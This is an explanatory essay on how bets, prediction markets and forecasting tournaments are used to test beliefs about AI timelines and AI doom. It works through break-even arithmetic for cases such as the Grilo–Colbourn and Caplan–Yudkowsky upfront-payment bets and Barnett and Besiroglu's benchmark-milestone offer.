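# Bets, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets on when transformative AI will arrive

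## What a bet can show about a belief

People who follow artificial intelligence disagree widely about when it will transform the world. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on how to plan under this uncertainty, quotes both. Argument has not settled the disagreement, and some of the people involved now bet with each other, trade on prediction markets or enter forecasting tournaments with prizes. They hope that people will state what they really think when money is at stake, and that the results will eventually show who was right.

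Vasco Grilo (2025) made one such challenge in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds against people who expected superintelligent AI much sooner than the typical expert does. The bet relied on an open question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defined superintelligence as AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field, including professional sport and cookery. If Metaculus settled the question unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, a month later. Otherwise, the other party would pay Grilo the same sum in January 2029, and he would give it to animal welfare organisations.

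Nobody accepted the bet in the discussion under the post. Grilo had also written to prominent people who worry about AI, without success, and thought the most likely explanation was that "they do not actually believe in short AI timelines". That is a lot to infer from a refusal, and whether it follows depends on exactly what the people who refused believe and on what $10,000 would be worth to them in 2029.

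### Timelines, and ways to put money on them

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a given level of AI will arrive. A "short" timeline puts much of the probability on the next few years. The level matters a good deal. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though the exact threshold varies between bets and markets. Forethought sets the transformative threshold at changes to civilisation such as half of all people becoming permanently unemployable or the global rate of technological progress doubling. The Metaculus threshold in Grilo's offer is in some ways higher, since an AI could cause those changes without being able to play football well.

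A single year leaves out most of the information in a timeline forecast, which spreads probability over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known people with short timelines. He considers 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought reports that he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

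On these figures neither man should take Grilo's bet. Even odds on the end of 2028 suit only someone whose median is that date or earlier, as Grilo himself pointed out when he offered to agree on a different one. (A few years ago Kokotajlo's median was 2027, for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Someone who still held that view would have more explaining to do.)

In a two-person bet, the parties agree on the odds, the deadline and the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding who has won. In a prediction market, many people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price moves as they trade. In a scored tournament, forecasters don't need an opponent to bet against. They write down probabilities for a set of questions, the organisers score these forecasts against what happened, and the best scorers share a prize pool.

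### The break-even probability

Suppose a bettor loses s dollars if an event fails to happen and wins w dollars if it does. With probability p for the event, the expected winnings are p·w and the expected losses are (1 − p)·s. The bet is worth taking when the winnings are larger, which rearranges to

p > s / (s + w)

A bettor's break-even probability is their stake divided by the sum of both stakes. It is 50% at even odds and lower at longer odds. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world economic output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, so the bet can be worth taking even if he thinks he will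 probably lose.

All this treats a dollar as equally useful in every future, which is a strange thing to assume about a bet on transformative AI. The winner might be too rich to care about $10,000, or dead. Let a dollar be worth u₀ to the bettor if the event fails and u₁ if it happens. The bettor should now accept when p·w·u₁ is greater than (1 − p)·s·u₀, and the break-even probability becomes

p = s·u₀ / (s·u₀ + w·u₁)

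Take Grilo's even odds and suppose that money keeps a tenth of its value after AI arrives. Then s and w are equal, u₁ is a tenth of u₀, and the threshold is 1/1.1, or 91%. Someone 80% sure of superintelligence by the end of 2028 should turn the bet down. Other odds and other discounts give these thresholds:

| Odds offered to the believer | Money keeps its full value | Keeps half | Keeps a tenth | Keeps a hundredth |
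|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

Longer odds can make up for the discount, but only if the sceptic is willing to offer them. A believer who puts the probability at 50%, and who would value money a tenth as much if transformative AI arrived, needs odds of at least 10 to 1. A sceptic at 5% who values money the same in both futures can offer up to 19 to 1, so the two can agree on a bet. A sceptic at 10% can offer only 9 to 1, so no bet suits both, although their probabilities differ by forty percentage points. If money will be worth nothing once transformative AI arrives, no odds are long enough, so some bettors have the sceptic pay first and collect a larger sum later if the world is still there.

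Pivocajs, a commenter on Grilo's offer, made this complaint, saying that either superintelligence comes and the bettor is dead with an extra $10,000, or it does not and the bettor pays. Grilo answered that a later deadline could compensate for doubts about payment. Someone with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after a win still expects to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake. The chance of payment enters the formula as u₁ does, and here it raises the break-even probability of winning from 50% to 56%. Grilo accepted that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough about payment.

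They also disagreed about whether the discount applies to money the winner plans to give away. Another commenter, OscarD, thought that a donation now could be worth much more than one after 2028 to a person with short timelines. Grilo replied that large donors should already be shifting money to the years where it does the most good, until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in another. OscarD doubted that they manage this, since Open Philanthropy seemed short of people to make AI grants. Grilo's argument has another problem that more staff would not solve. Even if a dollar does as much good on average in 2029 as in 2025, its value in 2029 could still depend on whether superintelligence has arrived, since money that comes even a month afterward is too late to affect how it was built.

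### Prices and scores

The price of a market contract shows the probability at which buying it breaks even. If a contract costs 61 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, the buyer risks 61 cents to win 39, so the break-even probability is 61/(61 + 39), or 61%. People who think the event is more likely than that have a reason to buy, and people who think it is less likely have a reason to sell. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the traders' average probability, weighted by their money.

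How roughly a bet measures a belief depends partly on its wording. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. To win, deBoer needed all 17 of his conditions to hold, including that unemployment not go above 18% and that no occupational category lose half its jobs. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, soon stood at 61%. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also gave deBoer about a 60% chance, but he left out the condition on occupations, which he thought was rash. Manifold traders disagreed about whether "category" in that condition meant one of the broad groups in the official statistics or something as narrow as interpreters and translators, whose jobs already look exposed, so some of the 39% chance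 they gave to deBoer losing came from doubt about the definition.

Bets in real money again have the problem that a dollar may be worth more in one outcome than in the other. Suppose every trader thinks transformative AI is 50% likely to arrive by some date and expects money to be worth a tenth as much if it does. Nobody will pay more than about 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives by then (0.5 × 0.1, divided by 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5). An outsider who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the traders thought arrival by that date was unlikely.

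Tournaments use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probability. The simplest is quadratic, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% and writes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Writing 90% raises that to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does writing 50%. If the penalty were the gap itself, not its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%, and would do best to exaggerate.

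Unlike a bet, a score of this kind elicits a specific probability, but the incentive to report it truthfully is weak. If a full point of penalty cost $100, overstating 70% as 90% would cost the forecaster $4 on average, which is not much reason to think carefully. Prizes awarded by rank can also reward exaggeration, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper.

### Reading an acceptance and a refusal

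Accepting a bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below the break-even point. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stakes $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. If both are betting to make money, Remmelt's probability is above one in six and Marcus's is below it. Remmelt would accept the same terms whether that probability was 20% or 90%.

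Even the bound that a bet places on a belief can be unreliable. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) records a wager on American unemployment. (A superforecaster is someone selected for an excellent record on short-range, mostly geopolitical, questions.) If the average rate in 2027 is above 8%, Grilo gives $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice, and otherwise Manheim gives $1,000 to one of Grilo's. Manheim's break-even probability is therefore one in three. But Manheim said that the bet was close to fair on his own estimates, that he made it mostly to put his pessimism on record, and that it was a useful hedge because the money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right. The unequal-values formula applies here in the opposite direction, so if a dollar were worth 50% more in a slump, his break-even probability would fall to 25%. His pessimism was also only partly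 about AI, since he expected trouble from American economic policy too. Another commenter, Dan Keys, objected to betting at nearly neutral odds just to have a bet. In his view, others learn most when both sides think they have a large edge.

A refused bet is harder to interpret, because people can decline bets they expect to win money on. In the same thread, Thomas Kwa gave a probability of more than 25% that global energy consumption would grow by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to stake $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, odds at which Kwa would break even if the probability were 25%. Kwa agreed that the bet looked profitable but declined it. He thought that financial markets would probably pay better for something so unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

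Most people also dislike risk, which raises the chance of winning they need before they accept a bet, by an amount that depends on how much they own. Someone with $15,000 in savings who values each doubling of wealth equally would need about a 68% chance to accept an even bet of $10,000, leaving aside how AI might change the value of money. Tying up the stakes also raises the required chance, even for someone indifferent to risk. If both sides hand their stakes to a third party for four years, and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, each needs a 61% chance of winning to break even.

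Betting also requires trust in the other party and in the wording. Karnofsky has agreed to let Caplan judge their bet, which Caplan calls humbling and few strangers would do. One critic of Grilo's offer pointed out that the Metaculus question measures the time from an earlier milestone, "weak AGI", to superintelligence. If the earlier milestone proved too vague to date, superintelligence could arrive and the question might still have no clear answer. Grilo replied that no money would then change hands, which is fair to both sides but would leave someone who expected to win with nothing. Others had better uses for $10,000 than a bet on a niche forum that would tie it up.

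Refusing a bet can look like evasion even when it is consistent with a person's stated forecast. Scott Alexander turned down the three-year version of deBoer's bet because his median for AGI was the early 2030s and large economic effects might take a few years more. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote, as quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. DeBoer took this for a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), but Alexander's stated dates gave him no reason to accept an even bet on 2029. The criticism would apply better to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had just predicted that most white-collar tasks would be automated within 12 to 18 months.

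### Sincerity and accuracy

A good bet can help show both whether people believe what they say about AI and whether they are right. The terms someone accepts are immediate evidence about their sincerity, but their accuracy can't be judged until the outcome is known.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 against $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. The bet made sense for Litt only if he put the chance of AI doing so below 25%, and there is no reason to doubt that he did. He conceded in August 2026, more than three years early, after OpenAI announced a batch of new mathematical results. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but Litt expected AI to reach that standard very soon. One outcome cannot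 refute a probability of, say, 20%, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. But Litt did not defend his estimate that way. He said in Be Giant magazine's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had expected slower progress and that the models had gained the abilities they lacked more easily than he had thought they would.

An executive who talks up AI to please investors, without believing it, may still name the right year. A bettor can also win while being wrong about the question that prompted the bet. Kling favoured deBoer to win the 2029 bet but still rejected his scepticism, because he expected many or all of the 17 conditions to fail within six or eight years.

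## Bets that pay the pessimist first: Caplan and Yudkowsky, Grilo and Colbourn

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings paid after that happens, so in January 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet that paid the pessimist first. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who has argued for many years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and Caplan considers the worry fanciful. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to send him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

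In an upfront-payment bet like this one, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. If the world ends, the pessimist has already had the use of the money and never repays it. If the world survives, the pessimist repays the original sum plus an extra amount. Both people are therefore alive to use the money whenever a payment is due.

### The wording and the interest rate

Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had drafted. They cover only "nonaligned" AI, roughly AI that no human controls. Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" at the deadline. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world, but not if someone builds an AGI and just turns it loose. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir has inherited more than $200 from him. The terms also rule out the argument that everyone only seems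 to be alive because an AI is deceiving them.

Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 5.5% a year. Caplan said he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real rates would stay below that. The end of the world would wipe out $100 in a savings account just as surely as it would wipe out Yudkowsky's promise. So Caplan only has to compare betting and saving in futures where people survive, and unless he would have preferred to spend the $100 straight away, the bet suits him about as well at a 30% chance of doom as at a 0.01% chance.

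For the pessimist the probability does matter, as long as the money gets spent in time. Suppose the pessimist receives X now and must repay m times X after T years if the world survives, and that money in hand earns a real return of r a year. By the settlement date the X is worth X(1 + r)^T, and the pessimist expects to repay (1 − p)·m·X, where p is the probability of doom. The break-even probability is

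p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / m

With a 5% annual return, $1 grows to about $1.89 in 13 years. Dividing by 2 gives about 0.94, so the break-even probability of doom by 2030 is about 6%. Yudkowsky could accept the bet even if he thought doom by then was very unlikely.

Yudkowsky also had an odd reason for making the bet, which he explained in a comment under Caplan's post. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the AI program AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and one on the American presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world, hoping that he would lose again and Caplan would win again. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, though he conceded that people might read something into his choice. Survival until 2030 had seemed to him the most he could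 reasonably ask for from Caplan's winning streak.

Another commenter there had bet with Yudkowsky in 2008. That person paid him $10 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. This bet tests a different belief, since it has no deadline and pays only if people survive the dangerous AI. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky could expect to profit only if he put the chance of both happening below 1%.

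### Ten thousand euros to PauseAI

The sums were trivial until 2024, when Vasco Grilo proposed a similar bet to Greg Colbourn, an investor who was very worried about AI. Grilo explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that he had sent 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause and wanted more money for it.

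Grilo transferred €10,000 immediately to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for the rise in US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. If he can't decide, for example because he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named, which was The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, when the bet was made. The condition does not mention AI, so a war that killed Colbourn and all his heirs would also cancel the debt.

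Grilo counted 3.67 years between the two payments. Doubling money in that time takes a real return of about 21% a year (2^(1/3.67) − 1). He invests in a global share fund and assumed it would return 5% a year in real terms, turning each euro into €1.20 over the same period. The bet offers him two euros for each one he pays, so it beats the fund if he expects to receive more than 60% of the money owed. He expected 90%. He put the gain at €8,000, enough on his estimates to improve 71,500 years of chickens' lives. Subtracting what the fund would have earned leaves about €6,000.

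By the same arithmetic, if Colbourn values the €10,000 at €12,000 in 2028 money, he breaks even when he has a 60% chance of repaying, which means a 40% chance of doom by the end of 2027. This assumes that he or PauseAI can use the money before then.

Grilo had put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, while Colbourn had said that AGI was "0-5 years away" and about 90% likely to mean doom. Taken literally, with the arrival date spread evenly over those five years, Colbourn's figures give about a 66% chance of doom before the bet ends. In the discussion under the post, Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay lower, at about 50%, and Grilo reported that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028. Colbourn said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year bet but had made an exception to get the first bet of its kind agreed.

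So Colbourn's probability was probably a little under 50%, slightly above the threshold. At 45%, he would expect to repay €11,000 for something worth €12,000 to him. He could have accepted any multiple up to about 2.2, while Grilo, expecting to receive 90% of the money, would have gained from anything above 1.33. They settled on 2, so Grilo got most of the benefit. Like Caplan's, Grilo's estimate of extinction made almost no difference to his decision, which depended mainly on whether Colbourn would pay.

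### Why not borrow from a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner objected that the 2017 bet was just a loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. He allowed that it made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record. Zach Stein-Perlman made a more specific version of this objection in the discussion of Grilo's bet. He argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years.

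At 10% interest, a loan that Colbourn repaid in one sum in January 2028 would cost him €14,200. The bet costs him €20,000 before adjusting for inflation, or about €22,300 if prices rise by 3% a year. He repays neither if the world ends first. The loan is therefore better if people survive and no worse if they don't, whatever probability he gives to doom. Someone who could get such a loan would not take the bet to make money, so the bet's terms can't be used to work out a break-even probability of doom.

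Most personal loans require monthly instalments, which weakens the argument a little. At 10% over the same period, the instalments would total about €12,000, and a borrower who expected the end in late 2027 would have paid nearly all of them by then, compared with nothing under the bet. But Stein-Perlman also suggested a way to borrow without instalments. Someone with $20,000 of investments can sell them, put $10,000 into a fund that borrows to double its exposure to the market, and still gain or lose about as much as before, with $10,000 left to give away.

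Colbourn replied that he had no stable income, so banks would not lend to him even though he owned property and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he thought the rate could rise above 15% over five years and that he might lose his collateral. If he borrowed to invest, he could lose everything in a 50% market fall. These obstacles are real, but they do not explain the price, because even at 15% a €10,000 loan would have grown to only €16,700 by January 2028.

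He also thought that $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than $19,000 at the end of 2027, because it might help to delay or prevent the catastrophe. Anyone who agreed with that estimate would gain from the bet at almost any chance of doom. The estimate explains why he wanted to raise money, but not why he raised it from Grilo, since a cheaper loan would have got the money to PauseAI just as soon.

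### Betting as advertising

Colbourn's main reason was publicity. He called the bet "putting my money where my mouth is" and hoped it would lead at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. The bet started a long argument on a forum, which a loan would not have done. He also chose a large sum for publicity, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. He originally wanted to bet against an opponent, ideally someone who wanted AI development to speed up, and worried that a bet with a fellow effective altruist would carry less weight.

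One commenter thought it was slightly bad for people to make public bets at a financial loss, present them as honest forecasts and expect to recover the loss in publicity for their cause. The commenter found the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which Srinivasan conceded, even worse. Another commenter agreed that using bets to send a message makes them less useful for finding out what people believe.

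If the publicity is worth €4,000 to Colbourn, in 2028 money, he gets €16,000 of value for an expected repayment of (1 − p) × €20,000, and his break-even probability of doom falls from 40% to 20%. If the publicity is worth €8,000, it falls to zero. An observer who does not know what the publicity is worth to him cannot infer his probability of doom from the terms of the bet.

Colbourn denied that the bet was a losing one even in money terms, since he gave himself a 50% chance of never repaying and expected his risky investments to more than double if people survived. The second part of that defence would justify borrowing at 21% even for someone who was not worried about AI at all. But a public bet has a cost that advertising normally does not. If people are still alive in 2028, the same forum will hear that he was wrong about the end of 2027, and someone who did not believe the forecast would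 be foolish to pay for that. The bet is decent evidence that he is sincere, then, and much weaker evidence for any particular number. (Nor was the loss ruinous. He expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027, so the repayment would be about 4% of the lowest figure.)

### Getting paid

A pessimist who takes money now may not have it to repay later, which economists call counterparty risk. The commenter Sasha pointed out that someone who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect their reputation, and could decide that spending all their money on preventing the catastrophe was worth breaking a promise. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people "burning the commons for short term gain" had caused the danger. Grilo had considered this possibility too, but he expected the world in 2028 to look much as it did in 2024, and so did not think Colbourn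 would be desperate enough to default. He was also reassured by Colbourn's altruistic motives.

Nobody seems to have found a good way to secure such a promise. Colbourn offered to stake up to $250,000, and several people offered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum. Another was interested in betting $1,000 to $10,000, but only with something like a building as security. Colbourn was willing to pledge a house that he rented out, but someone who had asked a lawyer told him that a court would not enforce the contract. Another commenter warned that the law might treat the arrangement as a mortgage, subject to rules on lending and maximum interest. An escrow agent could hold the stakes until the bet was settled, but both sides would have to trust the agent. Automated contracts on a blockchain would require Colbourn to lock up far more than the debt in case cryptocurrency prices fell.

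Requiring security also removes the reason for the bet, as Yudkowsky and others argued in 2024. If Colbourn has to lock up €20,000 to guarantee that Grilo gets paid, he could instead give PauseAI €10,000 and keep the other €10,000. PauseAI would get the same amount, and Colbourn would be €10,000 better off if people survive. Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half his money beyond the next five years anyway, since he thought the chance of surviving that long was about 50%. That explains why the lock-up would not bother him much, but not why betting would be better than donating from the same savings. An upfront-payment bet gives the pessimist an advantage over spending his own savings only if the optimist accepts a promise that is not fully secured.

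In March 2025 the forum member bruce tried a conditional gift deed, a written promise to make a gift if some condition holds. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time, and so would owe nothing after a catastrophe that left fewer survivors than that. bruce published the template for others to use, but warned that it did not guarantee enforcement. Neither side seems to have announced publicly whether Colbourn made the July 2026 payment.

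Caplan accepted Colbourn's word for a smaller sum. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (April 2026), Caplan announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 1 January 2030. He wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017, although Colbourn had tried to interest him in one as early as 2024.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive (before inflation) | Real interest per year |
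|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026, $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 21% |

bruce thought the odds in the gift deed were less favourable than Grilo's, and the total repayment is indeed only one and a half times the gift. But part of it comes early, so all three of Colbourn's deals cost him about the same annual rate. The most recent has a date he should like better, since it runs two years longer than Grilo's. Caplan likes it better too, because he doubles his money in under four years instead of 13.

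### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last few years, which he thought they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously. He was turning the loan objection against the pessimists, since they should have plenty of loans if loans are a better deal than his bets.

How much they should borrow depends on how sure they are. Take someone who earns the same amount before and after 2030, can borrow without interest, and values each doubling of spending equally. This person should borrow about 5% of one period's income if the chance of doom is 10%, and a third if it is 50%. Only near certainty justifies borrowing almost everything, because at lower probabilities the borrower may well have to live with the debt for decades. People who want to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe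 would borrow more if they thought money could help. Caplan's remark therefore has some force against people who say doom is nearly certain, but much less against someone who puts the chance at 20%.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, is among the most confident pessimists. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that he no longer saves for old age because he is so sure of an AI apocalypse. Like borrowing, not saving moves spending from later years to earlier ones, but it needs no lender or counterparty. It could also cost Soares far more than Colbourn's $500 if he is wrong. His decision partly answers Caplan, although outsiders have only his word for it and can't tell how much he would otherwise have saved.

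### What money cannot buy

Several years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that no bet of this kind was worth making for him. He put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50%, after which people could no longer change how AI turns out. That point might come well before any visible disaster. Money paid to him after it would be worth almost nothing to him, however long the odds. Being paid upfront did not help, because he could get a low-interest loan on better terms.

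He did not want the loan, though. He had enough money to continue his research, and what he lacked was knowledge of what needed doing and people to help him do it. He doubted that he could buy much of either. Others had told him that hiring people did more harm than good unless they were both very capable and committed to the same goals. Plenty of such people existed, but he thought many of them were working on the wrong things because they expected AI to take longer. (He had also bought shares in Google, which would make him money if AI came soon, but not the kind of help he wanted.)

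So he looked for people with longer timelines who would trade their work or attention:

- He would pay someone now, and if that person later came round to his view, they would admit publicly that he had been right and give him a platform.
- He would pay someone to discuss timelines with him for two hours on the record, and get a coupon for another two hours later.
- Someone would spend a fixed share of their working hours on projects of his choice for five years, and he would then spend the same share of his own hours on theirs for the rest of his life.

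The labour trade works like an upfront-payment bet, with hours instead of dollars. Someone with thirty working years left after the first five would give back six hours for each one received, which makes sense only if those later hours are likely to matter little. Kokotajlo thought the trade was probably too much to ask of anyone he did not already work well with. He also saw a flaw in the first idea, because the other person would decide whether he had been right and would have a reason to say he had not. He was not sure that the conversations would change anyone's mind.

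A safety researcher with longer timelines priced the conversations at $1,000 an hour for time spent on something with no impact, so four hours would cost at most $4,000. Kokotajlo said he might pay that. The researcher also offered to do it for free after a month or two, because it was useful for people in the field to understand each other, but did not expect to be persuaded. In the researcher's experience, people who say a discussion has changed their mind seldom behave much differently afterwards. A trade like this would show that Kokotajlo valued the time of people who disagreed with him, but a person with long timelines might value it too.

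He did bet money at least once, in a $1,000 bet against Tobias Baumann with a 2030 deadline. He mentioned it about two years later in a discussion of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, where someone had argued that the real stake in any public bet is credibility.

Another proposal is that a pessimist could bet money that governments will pass a strong safety measure, such as a moratorium on new data centres in the United States. If the measure passes, the pessimist wins and expects to live long enough to spend the money. If it fails, the pessimist loses money that probably wouldn't have been much use anyway. But the bet would reflect beliefs about both politics and AI, which nobody else could easily separate. It would also give whoever takes the other side a reason to stop the measure.

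### Grilo's later offers

In January 2025, Grilo offered to stake $10,000 in a bet tied to the Metaculus question on superintelligence. Pivocajs complained that the offer did not pay the pessimist first, and suggested a version that did. Grilo would pay $10,000 immediately, and Pivocajs would return it with an additional sum if superintelligence had not arrived by January 2029. Pivocajs thought an extra $10,000, which would match Grilo's original stakes, was too much, but would start to consider the bet at around $5,000 extra.

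Over four years, an extra $10,000 is equivalent to 19% annual interest after inflation, and an extra $5,000 to 11%. The lower rate is close to that on loans Colbourn could get, roughly as one would expect from the loan objection if a pessimist is not paying for publicity. Grilo said he had already made a similar bet, but he did not take up the new terms in that exchange.

Grilo's unemployment bet with David Manheim doesn't depend on the world ending or on a definition of superintelligence. It grew out of a conversation in which Grilo gave a median forecast of about 4% for American unemployment in 2027 and Manheim gave one above 6%. Grilo first proposed staking $10,000 against Manheim's $5,000. Manheim accepted the odds but reduced the stakes to $2,000 against $1,000, and they agreed on the bet in May 2025.

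Grilo soon offered Thomas Kwa the same two-to-one odds as Manheim, but for 2029 instead of 2027, which gave AI two more years to affect jobs. Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on unemployment or short timelines. He added that if Grilo would offer those odds for 2029, Manheim should have got at least three to one for 2027. After Kwa also turned down the bet on global energy use, Grilo made the same offer to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Lifland did not reply in the thread.

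In January 2026 Grilo approached the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who had just published her predictions for the year. By then he was including the loan objection in his offer, and he asked whether she could see a bet of up to $10,000 that would be good for both of them, given that he could invest his money and she could take out loans.

To win, Manheim needs a large rise in unemployment, to an average above 8%. The rate reached 4.6% in November 2025, the highest since September 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). Manheim has since said that the government might change how it reports the figures, or stop collecting them for political reasons. He would then expect the two of them to find an arbiter or call the bet off. The year that counts begins in January 2027, and the loser pays in January 2028, the same month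 that Colbourn's €20,000 falls due.

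## A bet on seven milestones: Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer

The winner of a bet is more likely to still have a use for the money if the bet is on an earlier, checkable event (a proxy milestone) than if it is on transformative AI itself. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who builds models to forecast AI, and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet on seven such milestones.

Barnett and Besiroglu were answering *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Based on a single week's papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, the writer gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years away from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". The writer wanted the leaders of effective altruism to campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

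Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied that the claim was strongly overstated and that the leaders might do something hasty. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a deadline:

- An AI scores above 80% in every one of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers everything from law to virology.
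- A laboratory trains a single model using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or using computing that would cost $1 billion to rent from cloud providers.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first program for each problem passing every test.
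- An AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot loads an ordinary dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, without breaking any and in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The original post's author withdrew the call for an alarm the next day as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by the probability.

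The resolution criteria were much longer than the list of milestones. A benchmark score would not count if any of the test questions had been in the model's training data. The robot had to fail in fewer than 1% of tests. In a dispute, Barnett and Besiroglu would email the first author of the relevant paper to ask whether the system qualified. Tesla itself had to publish the error rate, including mistakes that a human driver had stepped in to prevent.

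### Why benchmarks

People who worry about AI disagree about what the last few years before AGI will look like. On the "slow takeoff" view, AI automates more and more work, and the economy changes visibly before AI becomes extremely powerful. On the "fast takeoff" view, a fairly modest AI learns to improve itself and quickly becomes superintelligent, perhaps before it has much effect on the economy. A bet on economic growth would therefore be useless to someone who expects a fast takeoff. Barnett thought both camps would expect AI to do well on benchmarks before AGI arrived, so he and Besiroglu based their bet mostly on benchmarks.

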